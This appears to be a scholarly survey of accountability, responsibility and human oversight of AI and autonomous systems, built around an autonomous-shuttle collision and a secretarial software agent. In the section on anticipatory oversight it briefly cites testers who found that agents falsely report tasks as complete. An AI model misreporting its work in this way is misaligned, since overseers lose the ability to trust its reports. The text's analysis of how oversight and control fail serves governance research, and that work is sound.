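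Mulgan, in *'Accountability'* (2000), complained that the word had spread well beyond its core sense of being called to account. People had applied it to officials' inner sense of duty, to institutions that control officials without asking them for an account, to other ways of making officials responsive to the public, and to discussion between citizens in which nobody is called to account. Mulgan found these extensions understandable, because each concerns something close to the core practice, but he objected that they make external scrutiny seem less important. A shuttle company might describe its staff training, stop buttons and passenger surveys as accountability measures, even if nobody outside the company could demand an answer from it.

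By 2009 the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, in *Accountability*, had counted well over a hundred subtypes and usages of the term. His remedy, taken from the theory of classification, is to use a broader category when a case does not fit a definition, as one would call an orange a fruit rather than redefine "apple" to include it. He regards accountability as one of several methods of limiting power, along with economic pressure, public shame and even violence. A practice that limits power without requiring anyone to explain their conduct therefore belongs in that broader category.

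Bovens and his co-authors were more optimistic in the 2014 handbook. They found that the rival definitions share a common core, in which accountability means answering, after the event and with possible consequences, to someone with a legitimate claim to an account. About 40 per cent of recent papers used formal definitions compatible with this core. That is a fair amount of agreement for such a popular word, but most papers still defined it differently or did not define it.

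"Accountability" is also hard to translate. Bovens notes that French, Portuguese, Spanish, German, Dutch and Japanese have no exact equivalent and do not separate it from "responsibility" as English does. Dutch and German ministers still answer to their parliaments, so the practice exists without the word. But a translator with only one word for both may turn a demand that someone report to a forum into a demand that they be responsible, which could be meant in almost any of the senses Hart distinguished. This is an obvious problem for treaties. "Control" can also mislead, because the French *contrôle* is narrower, closer to checking something afterwards.

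### Moral accountability

Philosophers began to distinguish accountability from other kinds of responsibility in a debate about people with terrible upbringings. The philosopher Susan Wolf imagined a man, JoJo, whose father, an evil dictator, raised him to be a sadistic tyrant. JoJo tortures people and is happy to be the kind of person who does. His cruelty expresses his own values, and on some theories this is enough to make him responsible. But Wolf thought it might be unfair to hold him responsible, because his upbringing had left him unable to see that what he does is wrong.

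Gary Watson replied to Wolf in 1996 by distinguishing two "faces" of responsibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes. The first, attributability, applies when an action comes from a person's values and so shows something morally important about them. The second, which Watson calls accountability and the table of terms calls moral accountability, involves making demands on people and responding adversely if they fail to meet them. Adverse treatment raises questions of fairness that do not arise when we merely describe someone's character. One can therefore call JoJo cruel and still doubt that he deserves to suffer for it.

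Moral accountability needs no official forum, since anyone can resent an insult. But philosophers ask a similar question about who has the standing to blame whom. Many of them think hypocrites lack the standing to blame others for faults they themselves have and have not repented of. A rival shuttle firm with a bad record in fog might therefore lack the standing to reproach the company. But a regulator whose own officials drive recklessly can still demand a report, because its power comes from the permit.

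David Shoemaker argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that a complete theory of responsibility needs three types, and he developed the idea in a 2015 book. According to a review of the book, *Responsibility from the Margins* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability their judgement, and accountability their regard for others. Each type has its own emotional responses. Someone may have the capacity for one type but not another, so it can be right to respond to them in some ways and not in others.

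Shoemaker illustrates the difference between answerability and moral accountability with a married couple, George and Martha. In one story, Martha hints every year at what she would like for their anniversary, but George always gives her carnations, her least favourite flowers. She is disappointed but does not want to punish him. In the other story, she discovers that he has been having several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks Martha holds George answerable for the carnations and accountable for the affairs.

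In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Angela Smith (2012) replies to Shoemaker that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, to be responsible for something is to be open, in principle, to a demand to justify it. Such a demand makes sense only for things that reflect a person's judgement about what matters. We can ask a short man to explain his height, for example, but not to justify it.

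In Smith's version of the anniversary story, Martha loses patience and asks George, with obvious resentment, why he bothers when she doesn't like carnations. George has done exactly what he did in the original, so it would be odd if Martha's outburst changed the kind of responsibility he bears. Smith concludes that George is answerable in both of Shoemaker's stories, and that the affairs justify a stronger reaction because they are a more serious failure.

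Attributability is the harder case for Smith. Shoemaker describes a mother who goes on caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. He thinks it would be pointless to ask her to justify caring for him, but that her caring shows who she is. Smith suspects that the mother has reasons, such as the years she spent with her son. A woman who gave him up for adoption at birth would probably not feel the same way. Smith admits that such examples cannot settle the matter.

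Smith's better argument is that Shoemaker's test would count people as responsible for too much. Obsessive-compulsive disorder explains a lot of what a person does, but we do not hold people responsible for it. If we call Joe a coward for not visiting an injured friend, and then learn that he has a severe form of the disorder, we take the word back. In Smith's view, we were willing to call him a coward only while we thought he could answer for staying away.

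Smith is persuasive about George, because stronger reactions to worse conduct do not require a new kind of responsibility. But she does not claim that everyone who is answerable may be punished. She says the proper response also depends on how serious the failure was, the relationship between the people, and perhaps the critic's own moral standing, and she accepts that legal punishment may have further conditions. Even on her theory, then, the first question is whether someone must give reasons, and the second is what others may do to them.

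### Answering without fault

The legal philosopher Antony Duff bases his account of criminal law on this separation. In *Answering for Crime* (2007), he treats responsibility as being answerable to those who have the standing to call one to account, and distinguishes it from liability. By "liability" he means being open to blame as well as to conviction, which is broader than the purely legal sense in the table.

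His article *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) explains the difference with an example in which a neighbour tells you, "I drove into your car." It is too early to blame the neighbour, but you can expect an explanation, and you can criticise a neighbour who shrugs and walks away. The neighbour would have a justification if hitting the car was the only way to avoid a child who had run into the road, and an excuse if the steering had failed despite good maintenance. Both replies avert blame, but by giving either one the neighbour accepts that there was something to answer for. A neighbour who had been unconscious at the wheel after an unforeseeable fit would instead be denying responsibility altogether.

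A criminal trial has a similar structure. The defendant has something to answer for only after the prosecution proves that they committed the offence, for example by intentionally wounding someone. Self-defence may then be a sufficient answer. Some laws require an answer earlier. Under Britain's Food Safety Act 1990, a shopkeeper who sells unsafe food commits an offence but can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable precautions. Duff says such laws impose strict answerability, because the defendant must answer without proof of fault, but not strict liability. The rule for the owner of the crewless cargo ship worked the same way.

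Many people object that innocent defendants should not have to prove their innocence. Duff replies that people who plead self-defence already have to produce some evidence for it, and that everyday morality is similarly strict. If you knock over someone's vase, you have to explain yourself even if a running child pushed you. This describes well how people treat one another, but it does not fully answer the objection, because a shopkeeper who explains badly gets a criminal record, which is much worse than losing some of a neighbour's goodwill.

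Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), turns this feature of everyday morality into a theory, which he calls strict moral answerability. On this theory, causing a harm is enough to make a person morally answerable for it if they already had a duty to guard against harm of that type, even if they did not neglect that duty. In his main example, which comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Every driver has a duty to guard against accidents, and this driver caused one, so on Kiener's view the child's parents are entitled to an answer from him. He might only need to say that he took every care and that what happened was beyond his control. Sometimes an acknowledgement or an apology is enough.

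Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the death does not reflect his judgement. Kiener argues against this, starting from Gardner's idea that when you cannot do what you have reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. If you promised to take your children to the beach and could not, you would have reason to go tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Kiener then asks what the next best thing would be for the driver. The driver clearly must not tell the parents that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. That would be disrespectful and would add a new harm to the one they have already suffered. He avoids this by recognising their right to an answer.

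Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. A defender of Smith could agree with Kiener about how the driver should behave and still call that behaviour decency or compassion. For Smith, answering means justifying something that reflects one's judgement, and the driver made no judgement in favour of hitting the child. In *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), Kiener replies to the related objection that strict answerability is a contradiction in terms. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an answer. The driver can acknowledge the death and describe his precautions, but he has no reasons to give for the death itself.

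Kiener's theory also offers a response to the problem of many hands. He imagines a crash with two causes. Carol designed a car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear air. Dan, the owner, bought fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet roads. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, since a small contribution does not remove the duty to answer, though it may make the duty less stringent. Strict answerability is the central idea of his book *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (Kiener, 2025).

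### A harm the company could not have prevented

The traditions are easiest to compare in a case where no one is at fault. Suppose the steering of one of the shuttles fails because of a flaw inside a steel part that no inspection then in use could have found. The shuttle mounts the pavement and breaks a pedestrian's arm. The company had followed the maintenance schedule exactly, and it could have prevented the injury only by not running a bus service.

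The company is accountable for what happened because its permit requires it to report even when it is not at fault. The regulator may well judge the company favourably. The company can still face consequences, since the regulator may take all six shuttles off the road until the company has replaced the part.

The company is not morally accountable. Theories of moral accountability are mostly about individuals, so the operations manager can stand in for the company. She met every demand anyone could fairly have made of her, so on Watson's account there are no grounds for treating her adversely. On Shoemaker's account, nothing she did shows a lack of regard for pedestrians. A newspaper that called the company "accountable for the injury" would be right about the duty to report, but many readers would read that as an accusation.

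Whether anyone is answerable to the pedestrian depends on the theory. For Smith, the manager can be asked to justify running the service and choosing that maintenance schedule, which she can do well, but she has nothing to justify about the broken arm. Duff's example of the well-maintained car suggests that someone has to offer the excuse before it can count. Kiener would add that the company helped cause the injury by putting the shuttle on the road and had a duty to guard against collisions, so the pedestrian is entitled to hear from the company directly.

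These duties also have different sources. If the government abolished the permit system, the company would no longer have to account to the regulator, but on Kiener's view it would still owe the pedestrian an answer. Conversely, no forum has the power to question the passenger who kept quiet in the fog, even if that passenger deserves blame.

### Two features of accountability for AI

Researchers who write about AI often start from Bovens's definition, which combines explaining with facing consequences. Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022) argue in *Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies*, a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, that researchers should keep these two features apart. They call the second "being held responsible" rather than a "sanction", because lawyers associate that word with punishment. It can be moral, as when people reproach someone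 or demand an apology, or legal, as when a court orders compensation. It can also be positive, as when people praise someone.

One reason to separate accountability from responsibility is that more people usually have to explain what happened than are held responsible for it. An employee may have to give evidence in court about an accident even though the employer owed the legal duty to the victim. Another reason is that machines cannot explain anything, although some writers call AI systems accountable because they explain themselves. Some techniques help people explain what machines do, but a person still has to give the explanation to whoever is entitled to it.

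Finally, different kinds of explanation support different responses. Suppose a system recommends insulin for a patient. One kind of explanation describes what the system did, which was to recommend insulin. Another gives a cause, for example that the insulin lowered the patient's glucose level. A third gives a reason why the recommendation was right, such as that simpler treatments had failed and insulin was likely to preserve the patient's life. The comment calls this third kind a normative explanation and holds that accountability needs it most.

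Explainable AI, a family of techniques for making a model's workings easier to understand, helps mainly with description and to some extent with causes. It can show which facts about the patient most influenced the output, or how the output would have changed with a different input, but not that the output was a good one. The people who developed or used the system have to argue for that, and Porter and colleagues warn that they may be tempted to hide behind technical data instead. In the shuttle case, such a technique might reveal which features of the camera image led the software to estimate ninety metres, but the regulator could not learn from it why anyone thought eighty metres was a safe limit, or why one supervisor was enough.

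Moral judgement depends mostly on normative explanations. If engineers can truthfully say that they installed automatic emergency braking for good reasons that the people affected could not reasonably reject, it would be unfair to blame them when the braking injures someone in a rare case. The law often requires less, since under strict liability a court needs to know only that the defendant had the right connection with the harm, regardless of the defendant's reasons.

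Because of these differences, better explanations do not automatically help injured people, who will not get what they want as long as it is unclear how to hold people responsible for harm from AI. Porter and colleagues worried in 2022 that the attention given to explanation could obscure how unsettled this other feature of accountability was. Dividing accountability into two features also leaves out the middle of Bovens's sequence, in which the forum asks questions and reaches a judgement. The forum has to decide whether the engineers' reasons were good enough, which a regulator without its own engineers may find difficult even with complete logs.

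## Human oversight and how it differs from control

Human oversight is meant to make collisions less likely, whereas a regulator usually deals with a collision after it has happened. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence what the system does. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that someone has to designate the overseers, train them and give them a place in an organisation.

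Oversight is therefore an assigned role, whereas control is a power, and a person can have either without the other. If the wire behind one of the shuttle supervisor's stop buttons comes loose unnoticed, the supervisor still oversees that shuttle and has the same duty to watch it, but can no longer stop it. A hacker who breaks into the control room's network and can start and stop all six shuttles has at least as much control as the supervisor, but has no oversight role, because nobody gave the hacker the job of keeping cyclists safe.

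Control can also be partial. The supervisor can stop a shuttle but not steer it. A job title such as "safety supervisor" does not describe these limits. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm they cannot prevent.

### When an overseer is effective

Sterz and colleagues argue that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. An overseer is effective if they meet four conditions, each of which is necessary for reliably reducing a risk: causal power (some available action would avert the risk), self-control (they are able to carry out that action), epistemic access (they know about the risk and the action) and fitting intentions (they want to avert the risk).

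How much causal power an overseer needs depends on the system. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of software that recommends university applicants may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider. Overseers have no causal power if they can only watch, or if they have only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. An unattractive option is still a real one, even if it means halting a whole production line. The shuttle supervisor therefore had some causal power. They could have pressed the button during the four seconds before the collision, although the shuttle may not have been able to stop in time. They could also have stopped all six shuttles when the fog came down, which would have left the passengers stranded on the road.

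The supervisor's main problem was a lack of epistemic access. Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are possible and what they would achieve. This knowledge does not have to be perfect, but the supervisor did not see the cyclist, and neither an alarm nor the visibility estimate indicated a problem. The supervisor may also never have learned that the software can overestimate visibility. Watching more closely does not always help, because a machine's behaviour can be hard to interpret. *Who is controlling whom?* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023) reports that people who saw the beginning of a simulated moon landing predicted the outcome correctly 68 per cent of the time with a human pilot and 58 per cent with an AI.

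Self-control means that the overseer can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out. Someone who is having a seizure or has hardly slept may lack it. Sterz and colleagues add that overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job much like the supervisor's, may be so dull that a normal person cannot help letting their mind wander. On the foggy morning, the supervisor was instead occupied with a passenger who needed help with a jammed door. The supervisor was alert and free to look away from the door, so they had self-control in the ordinary sense. But Sterz and colleagues also require that an overseer be in a position to keep paying attention, which is hard with six feeds to watch and a worried passenger to help.

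An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce risks while giving proper weight to other interests, such as those of the passengers. Nothing in the story suggests that the supervisor lacked such intentions. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software could meet the other three conditions and still use the position to overturn good decisions. More ordinary pressures, such as having to write a report after every stop, might also make the supervisor hesitate to press the button without a good explanation ready. Designers can do little about ill will, but *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

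Sterz and colleagues hold that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and that an effective overseer is a morally responsible one who also has fitting intentions. An overseer who sees the cyclist and could stop the shuttle, but doesn't care enough to do so, is ineffective yet morally responsible. The supervisor did not know about the cyclist, so they were not morally responsible for stopping the shuttle in those four seconds. The company may still be responsible, since several people can be responsible for the same risk. Overseers seem to see themselves in a similar way. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash.

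A supervisor who missed the cyclist while watching football on a phone would also have lacked the relevant knowledge, but it would be odd to excuse them for that reason. The natural reply is to apply this account's conditions to an earlier moment, when the supervisor could have put the phone away.

The definition is also vague about how much power and knowledge is sufficient. Sterz and colleagues consider this an advantage, because different systems need different kinds of overseer and oversight can be more or less effective. But after any accident, one can say that the overseer's knowledge must have been insufficient. The conditions are therefore more useful for designing a control room than for judging one after an accident. Gaube and colleagues instead judge effectiveness by whether oversight makes harm less likely and less severe, which is easier to test over thousands of trips than on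 a single trip.

### More than one overseer

*Keeping an Eye on AI* grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, and was partly a response to the oversight requirement in the EU's AI Act. Its framework separates the task that an AI system performs or assists from the oversight of that task. In one example, software looks for bleeding in brain scans, and radiologists use its findings to make a diagnosis. The software, the radiologists and the hospital's procedures belong to the task layer. A senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who checks whether the software is getting worse belong to the oversight layer. One person can have several roles. A radiologist who uses the software and also corrects its errors is both a user and an overseer.

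Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into at least three parts. Real-time overseers watch individual outputs and can correct or stop them before they do harm. Systemic overseers look at many outputs together and can retrain the system or change the way people work with it. Compliance overseers enforce regulations and contracts.

In the shuttle case, the supervisor is the real-time overseer. A systemic overseer could be an engineer who checks the software's visibility estimates against a weather station's readings every month. That engineer might have discovered the error in fog long before anyone was hurt, without watching a live feed. A compliance officer could check whether the company was running the service as its permit required.

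All of them monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and then intervene. Monitoring works only if the right information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. On the foggy morning, nobody noticed the cyclist, who was visible, and the available visibility estimate was wrong. An overseer can intervene only if they have the authority, skill and willingness to act and a feasible action is available. An overseer who cannot deal with a problem can pass it on. For example, if the supervisor had noticed on an earlier day that the estimates looked too high, they could have told the engineer.

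This idea of oversight is broader than that of Sterz and colleagues, who hold that an overseer may also monitor a system's performance or make engineering decisions, but that these tasks are not themselves oversight. The broader usage seems better for autonomous systems, because the engineer with the weather data may do more to protect cyclists than the person at the screens. But if nearly everyone who maintains or checks a system counts as an overseer, a company can truthfully claim to have plenty of oversight when nobody is watching the road.

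Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two official overseers might each leave the work to the other. The trials show that the template can expose problems on paper, but they did not measure whether oversight improved. People who rely on AI may also gradually lose the expertise they need to oversee it, a dilemma that Gaube and colleagues describe but that their framework cannot remove.

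### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Article 36, a non-governmental organisation, first used it in a 2013 report on British policy, and by May 2014 it had become a major theme of UN talks. It refers to control of a kind sufficient to keep humans morally responsible for what a system does, but at first nobody had worked out what that would take. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, studied campaigners' statements and the weapons then in use, and identified three components:

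1. The operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, ensure effective control over its use.

Horowitz and Scharre wanted a definition that fitted existing weapons. A fighter pilot who fires at an enemy beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers and may have only seconds to decide. A computer then guides the missile. Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful human control, so under their definition an operator must make a decision but does not have to see the target or steer the weapon. The shuttle supervisor made no decision about the shuttle that hit the cyclist.

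The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven wanted a more general theory that engineers could also use for civilian systems. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) begins with people who are in the loop but lack meaningful control. One is an operator who pushes a button "in a reflex when a light goes on", a phrase taken from Horowitz and Scharre. Sterz and colleagues accept a reflex as a real decision in one of their examples, but there the overseer sees that a robot is about to injure a worker, whereas the operator who responds to a light may not know what it means. Another of the paper's examples is someone who can influence events substantially but does not understand what the system can and cannot do.

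Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements for responsibility: responsiveness to reasons and ownership of one's way of deciding. They treat an autonomous system as part of the way people decide and act, and turn each requirement into a condition that the whole arrangement of people and machines must meet. They call these conditions tracking and tracing.

A system tracks human reasons if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that you know something only if you would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Similarly, to find out whether a system tracks something, one has to ask what it would do if things were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software trained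 to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well, but it had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf, so it was not tracking the difference between the animals.

For the shuttles, two of the relevant conditionals are:

- If visibility were below eighty metres, the shuttle would pull over.
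- If the company raised the limit to a hundred and twenty metres, the shuttle would pull over below a hundred and twenty.

The shuttle may well have responded to the company's instructions. But on the foggy morning, it kept going when visibility was about fifty metres. It therefore failed to track the reason for the limit, which is that the shuttle should not drive when it cannot detect people in time.

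The reasons can belong to designers, legislators or others besides the operator. A driverless vehicle, for example, should follow the traffic rules even if its passenger would prefer to break them. The reasons can also be bad ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who uses a weapon to gain an advantage, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. They hold that the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly culpable. Engineers can improve tracking without changing the machine. A vehicle that is bad at dealing with cyclists may track the relevant reasons well enough on a road with separate cycle lanes.

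The **tracing** condition extends an idea from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to respond to reasons at the time of a crash, but is responsible because of an earlier decision to drink before driving. The same idea applies to the supervisor who was watching football. At least one person involved in the design or use of an autonomous system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them, or react to them in other moral ways, because of what the system does.

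Both requirements must apply to the same person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will take responsibility for using it. The commanders do, but they overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Nobody intends misuse, and the two groups together have all the necessary understanding, but no individual has both parts of it. This could easily have happened with the shuttles. The engineers may have known that the software works poorly in fog and assumed that the company would watch the weather. The company may have known that people would blame it for an accident and assumed that the software would always pull over in time.

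Giving a person a stop button does not guarantee that either condition is met. The button connects the shuttle to the supervisor's reasons only if the supervisor notices when there is a reason to press it. On the foggy morning, the shuttle kept going despite an excellent reason to stop, so the supervisor and the shuttle together did not track that reason. As for tracing, a supervisor who has never heard of the problem with fog cannot understand what the system can do. A supervisor hired mainly to help passengers with doors may also not expect anyone to blame them for the driving. The supervisor's presence therefore does not satisfy the tracing condition, though someone else could still satisfy it.

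Conversely, a system can be under meaningful human control without an operator, as Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues argue in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022). A shuttle without a supervisor could qualify if it responded reliably to the right reasons and someone at the company understood both the shuttle and their own role. This use of "control" is surprising because it could apply to a shuttle that nobody can stop. In this theory, meaningful human control is closer to a standard for the design of the whole arrangement than to a role, like oversight, or simply a power to intervene. A stop button may or may not help to meet that standard.

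### Whose reasons does a system track?

A single action can have many reasons. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges them on a scale from proximal to distal. When a car steers right, the driver's proximal reason may be to leave the motorway, while more distal reasons may be to get home and to be well rested for work. A car can respond well to proximal reasons, such as the need to slow down for a bend, and still fail to respond to the driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly.

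In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that this scale mixes up two kinds of reason: motivating reasons, which are the beliefs and desires that lead people to act, and normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons. People under the influence of strong drugs still act on beliefs and desires, but they are not in control because they fail to respond to good reasons to stop.

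Veluwenkamp's main objection starts from the view, held by many consequentialists, that normative reasons are the same for everyone, so if an action would make the world better, everyone has a reason to bring it about. On this view, the company, the engineers, the passengers and a stranger in another country all have the same reason to want the shuttle to brake for a cyclist. A shuttle that brakes tracks the reasons of all of them, so tracking cannot show which of them is responsible for it. Veluwenkamp concludes that anyone who wants to use tracking to attribute responsibility must reject such theories and hold that some reasons belong to particular people.

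One could reply that the tracing condition can identify the responsible person. That would save the theory as a whole, but tracking would then show only how well the system behaves, and defenders of tracking have claimed more for it than that. Both conditions also face the difficulty, discussed in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025), that the relevant reasons sometimes do not settle what to do.

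### Oversight before an agent acts

The engineer Thomas Sheridan studied what people do when they supervise a machine that operates a process instead of operating it themselves. He called this supervisory control and divided it into five functions: planning the task, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the result. In the shuttle service, the company did the planning, the manufacturer did most of the teaching, and the supervisor was left with monitoring and intervening. Monitoring is the hardest of these functions to do well for long, because attention drifts and unusual events start to seem normal.

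*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to software agents, which plan and carry out tasks in many steps. In its example, an agent works as a secretary for the head of a research group. It sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines unimportant requests and refers some matters to her, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approved every step, the agent would save her very little work. She could instead review overall patterns from time to time, but by then the harm might already have happened.

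Some harm is also invisible in any single step. Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. But students tend to ask for supervision at short notice, so most of the people it turns away are students. The head of the group cares about mentoring and would object to this pattern, even though she might have approved each refusal. The agent might also forward an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people who each had a reason to see it, and so circulate confidential work far more widely than she would allow.

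Baum and colleagues therefore want her to do more of the overseeing before the agent starts. They call this anticipatory oversight. It requires a written "normative agenda", which has four kinds of content:

| Content | What it settles | What the secretary's agenda might include |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and which aims come first | Answer routine messages within a day |
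| Authorisation boundaries | What the agent may and may not do | Send no unpublished work outside the group |
| Considerations | Values and commitments to weigh when the rules do not settle a case | Supervising students matters more than giving interviews |
| Escalation triggers | When the agent must hand a matter back | Ask before declining a student for the second time |

A good human secretary would pick up much of this through training and conversation. Baum and colleagues think the head of the group cannot rely on an agent to do the same, so she has to write it down. She cannot write down everything, and a fixed list of rules would not work anyway. For example, the agent may normally decline unexpected media requests, but not if the journalist is an old collaborator. The agenda should therefore give reasons that other reasons can outweigh. It also needs a way to make the agent follow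 it, such as training the agent to respond to those reasons or placing technical limits on the tools it can use.

Oversight then proceeds in a cycle. In the specification phase, the head of the group writes the agenda, perhaps after trying out a draft on simulated messages. In the action phase, the agent works by itself unless a trigger makes it hand something back. In the inspection phase, she compares what it did with the agenda. She may discover that she had strong views about student meetings that she had never written down, or that the agent had to choose between two commitments she had not ranked. Students and other people the agent affected may also object. She then revises the agenda, and the cycle begins again. Ordinary monitoring and intervention are still part of this cycle, because the escalation triggers determine when a human steps in.

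For this to work, the technology must represent reasons, leave records that a person can read, and adopt revisions quickly. Baum and colleagues think that current agents do not meet these requirements in any demanding sense. They cite a study whose testers found eleven kinds of failure in working agents, including false reports that a task was complete. They conclude that people should postpone using a high-risk agent if its oversight depends on requirements that nobody can yet meet.

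Baum and colleagues answer Veluwenkamp by appealing to roles. The head of the group has a reason to protect confidential work as a member of her institution, and a reason to make time for these students as their supervisor. Even if a reason ultimately holds for everyone, it enters the agenda through one of her roles. The agent therefore tracks her reasons in particular, and she is answerable for its conduct. Baum and colleagues accept that this limits the theory to cases where someone has such a role.

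This answer works for the secretary, but it seems to depend mostly on the roles. The head of the group is the students' supervisor and uses the agent to run her diary, which already gives us good grounds for holding her responsible, whether or not the agent tracks anything. The answer is also harder to apply to the shuttles, because the manufacturer, the company and the supervisor all have roles that give them reasons to protect cyclists.

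Baum and colleagues consider several objections to their account. One is that the agenda and inspection records could satisfy an auditor while changing nothing. They admit that their account cannot prevent this and claim only that it makes such empty compliance easier to recognise. Another objection is that the head of the group may, by bad luck, write a sensible agenda that does not cover the case that matters. They reply that she must still answer for the outcome, in the strict sense that Kiener defends, but deserves no blame if she could not reasonably have foreseen the case.

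The workload is a more serious practical problem. She has to read records regularly and keep revising the agenda, and Baum and colleagues expect the arrangement to fail if she gets no support. Her employer may also dictate parts of the agenda, and students can object only if they have the standing and resources. Nobody knows how many records a person can inspect before their attention fades, as it does when people monitor live feeds. The account covers only one person who oversees one or more agents. It does not yet cover several overseers who share the job, agents that negotiate with one another, or an organisation in place of the head of the group.

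The eighty-metre rule in the shuttle collision was a reasonable boundary that people had set in advance. It failed because the software had to judge for itself whether the fog was thick enough for the rule to apply. An escalation trigger has the same weakness whenever it depends on the agent's own judgement, since an agent that is wrong about a student's message may also be wrong about whether to ask a person.

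## How the three depend on one another

The most detailed attempt to work out how responsibility, accountability and human oversight depend on one another comes from research on autonomous weapons. Ilse Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the fullest version. She wrote this doctoral thesis with the support of the Royal Netherlands Army, and had developed its main ideas with Santoni de Sio and the AI researcher Virginia Dignum. The three of them make four claims:

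- Accountability is a kind of backward-looking responsibility.
- People have to be accountable in order to be responsible.
- They need control in order to give an account of their actions.
- Holding them to account requires a mechanism of oversight.

If all four were true, nobody could give an account of what an uncontrollable weapon did, so nobody would be accountable for it, and therefore nobody would be responsible for it.

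These claims are hard to judge partly because their key terms come from different sources. The three researchers use Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires a forum. They take their types of responsibility from van de Poel, who also uses the word "accountability" but does not require a forum.

### Is accountability a form of control?

Political scientists disagree about how accountability relates to control. An agent is a person or organisation that acts for someone else, called the principal. Arthur Lupia calls an agent accountable whenever the principal can control it. Jonathan Koppell describes a similar view, in which X controls Y if X can induce Y's behaviour, and Y is then accountable to X.

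Neither formula includes any requirement to explain, so both are too broad. Suppose the hacker in the shuttle company's network threatens to stop all six shuttles unless the company changes its timetable, and the company gives in. The hacker has induced the company's behaviour, but the company does not owe the hacker an explanation.

Bovens similarly objects that people can use orders, laws and regulations to control someone, in the English sense of having power over them, and that none of these is a procedure in which an actor explains itself to a forum. He concludes that accountability is only one form of control, and Verdiesen agrees.

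Even this may be slightly too strong if control means the power to make someone behave as one intends. A regulator could question the shuttle company every month, impose small fines, and never get it to hire a second supervisor. The company would be accountable to the regulator, which would have some influence over it but little control. Bovens's definition requires only that the forum can judge and that consequences may follow, so it is safer to call accountability a means of control that may not work.

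Lawyers often distinguish control from accountability by timing, so that control means taking part in a decision beforehand and accountability means reviewing it afterwards. In *Accountability in the Regulatory State*, the legal scholar Colin Scott finds this unhelpful because anyone who can call others to account already has some control over them, and he prefers to place the two on a continuum. If a distinction is needed, he would call the right to take part beforehand "managerial control" and the later review "accountability-based control". Verdiesen adopts this distinction but not Scott's doubts about it.

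Those doubts are reasonable, because people sometimes have to account for their actions before they can take the next step. Scott wrote about British public services, in which authority, information and expertise were spread over many organisations. Each organisation needed the others in order to act, so it had to keep justifying some of its actions to them. The shuttle company might be in this position if it wanted to extend the route. It would need data from the manufacturer and consent from the regulator, and both could first ask how it had handled the existing route.

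Madalina Busuioc, who studied the agencies of the European Union, divides control into three types:

- Control beforehand sets the limits within which the agent may act.
- Ongoing control is informal and direct, and specifies the agent's goals but not the particular actions.
- Control afterwards is accountability: the agent reports, and the principal discusses and evaluates whether the agent stayed within the limits.

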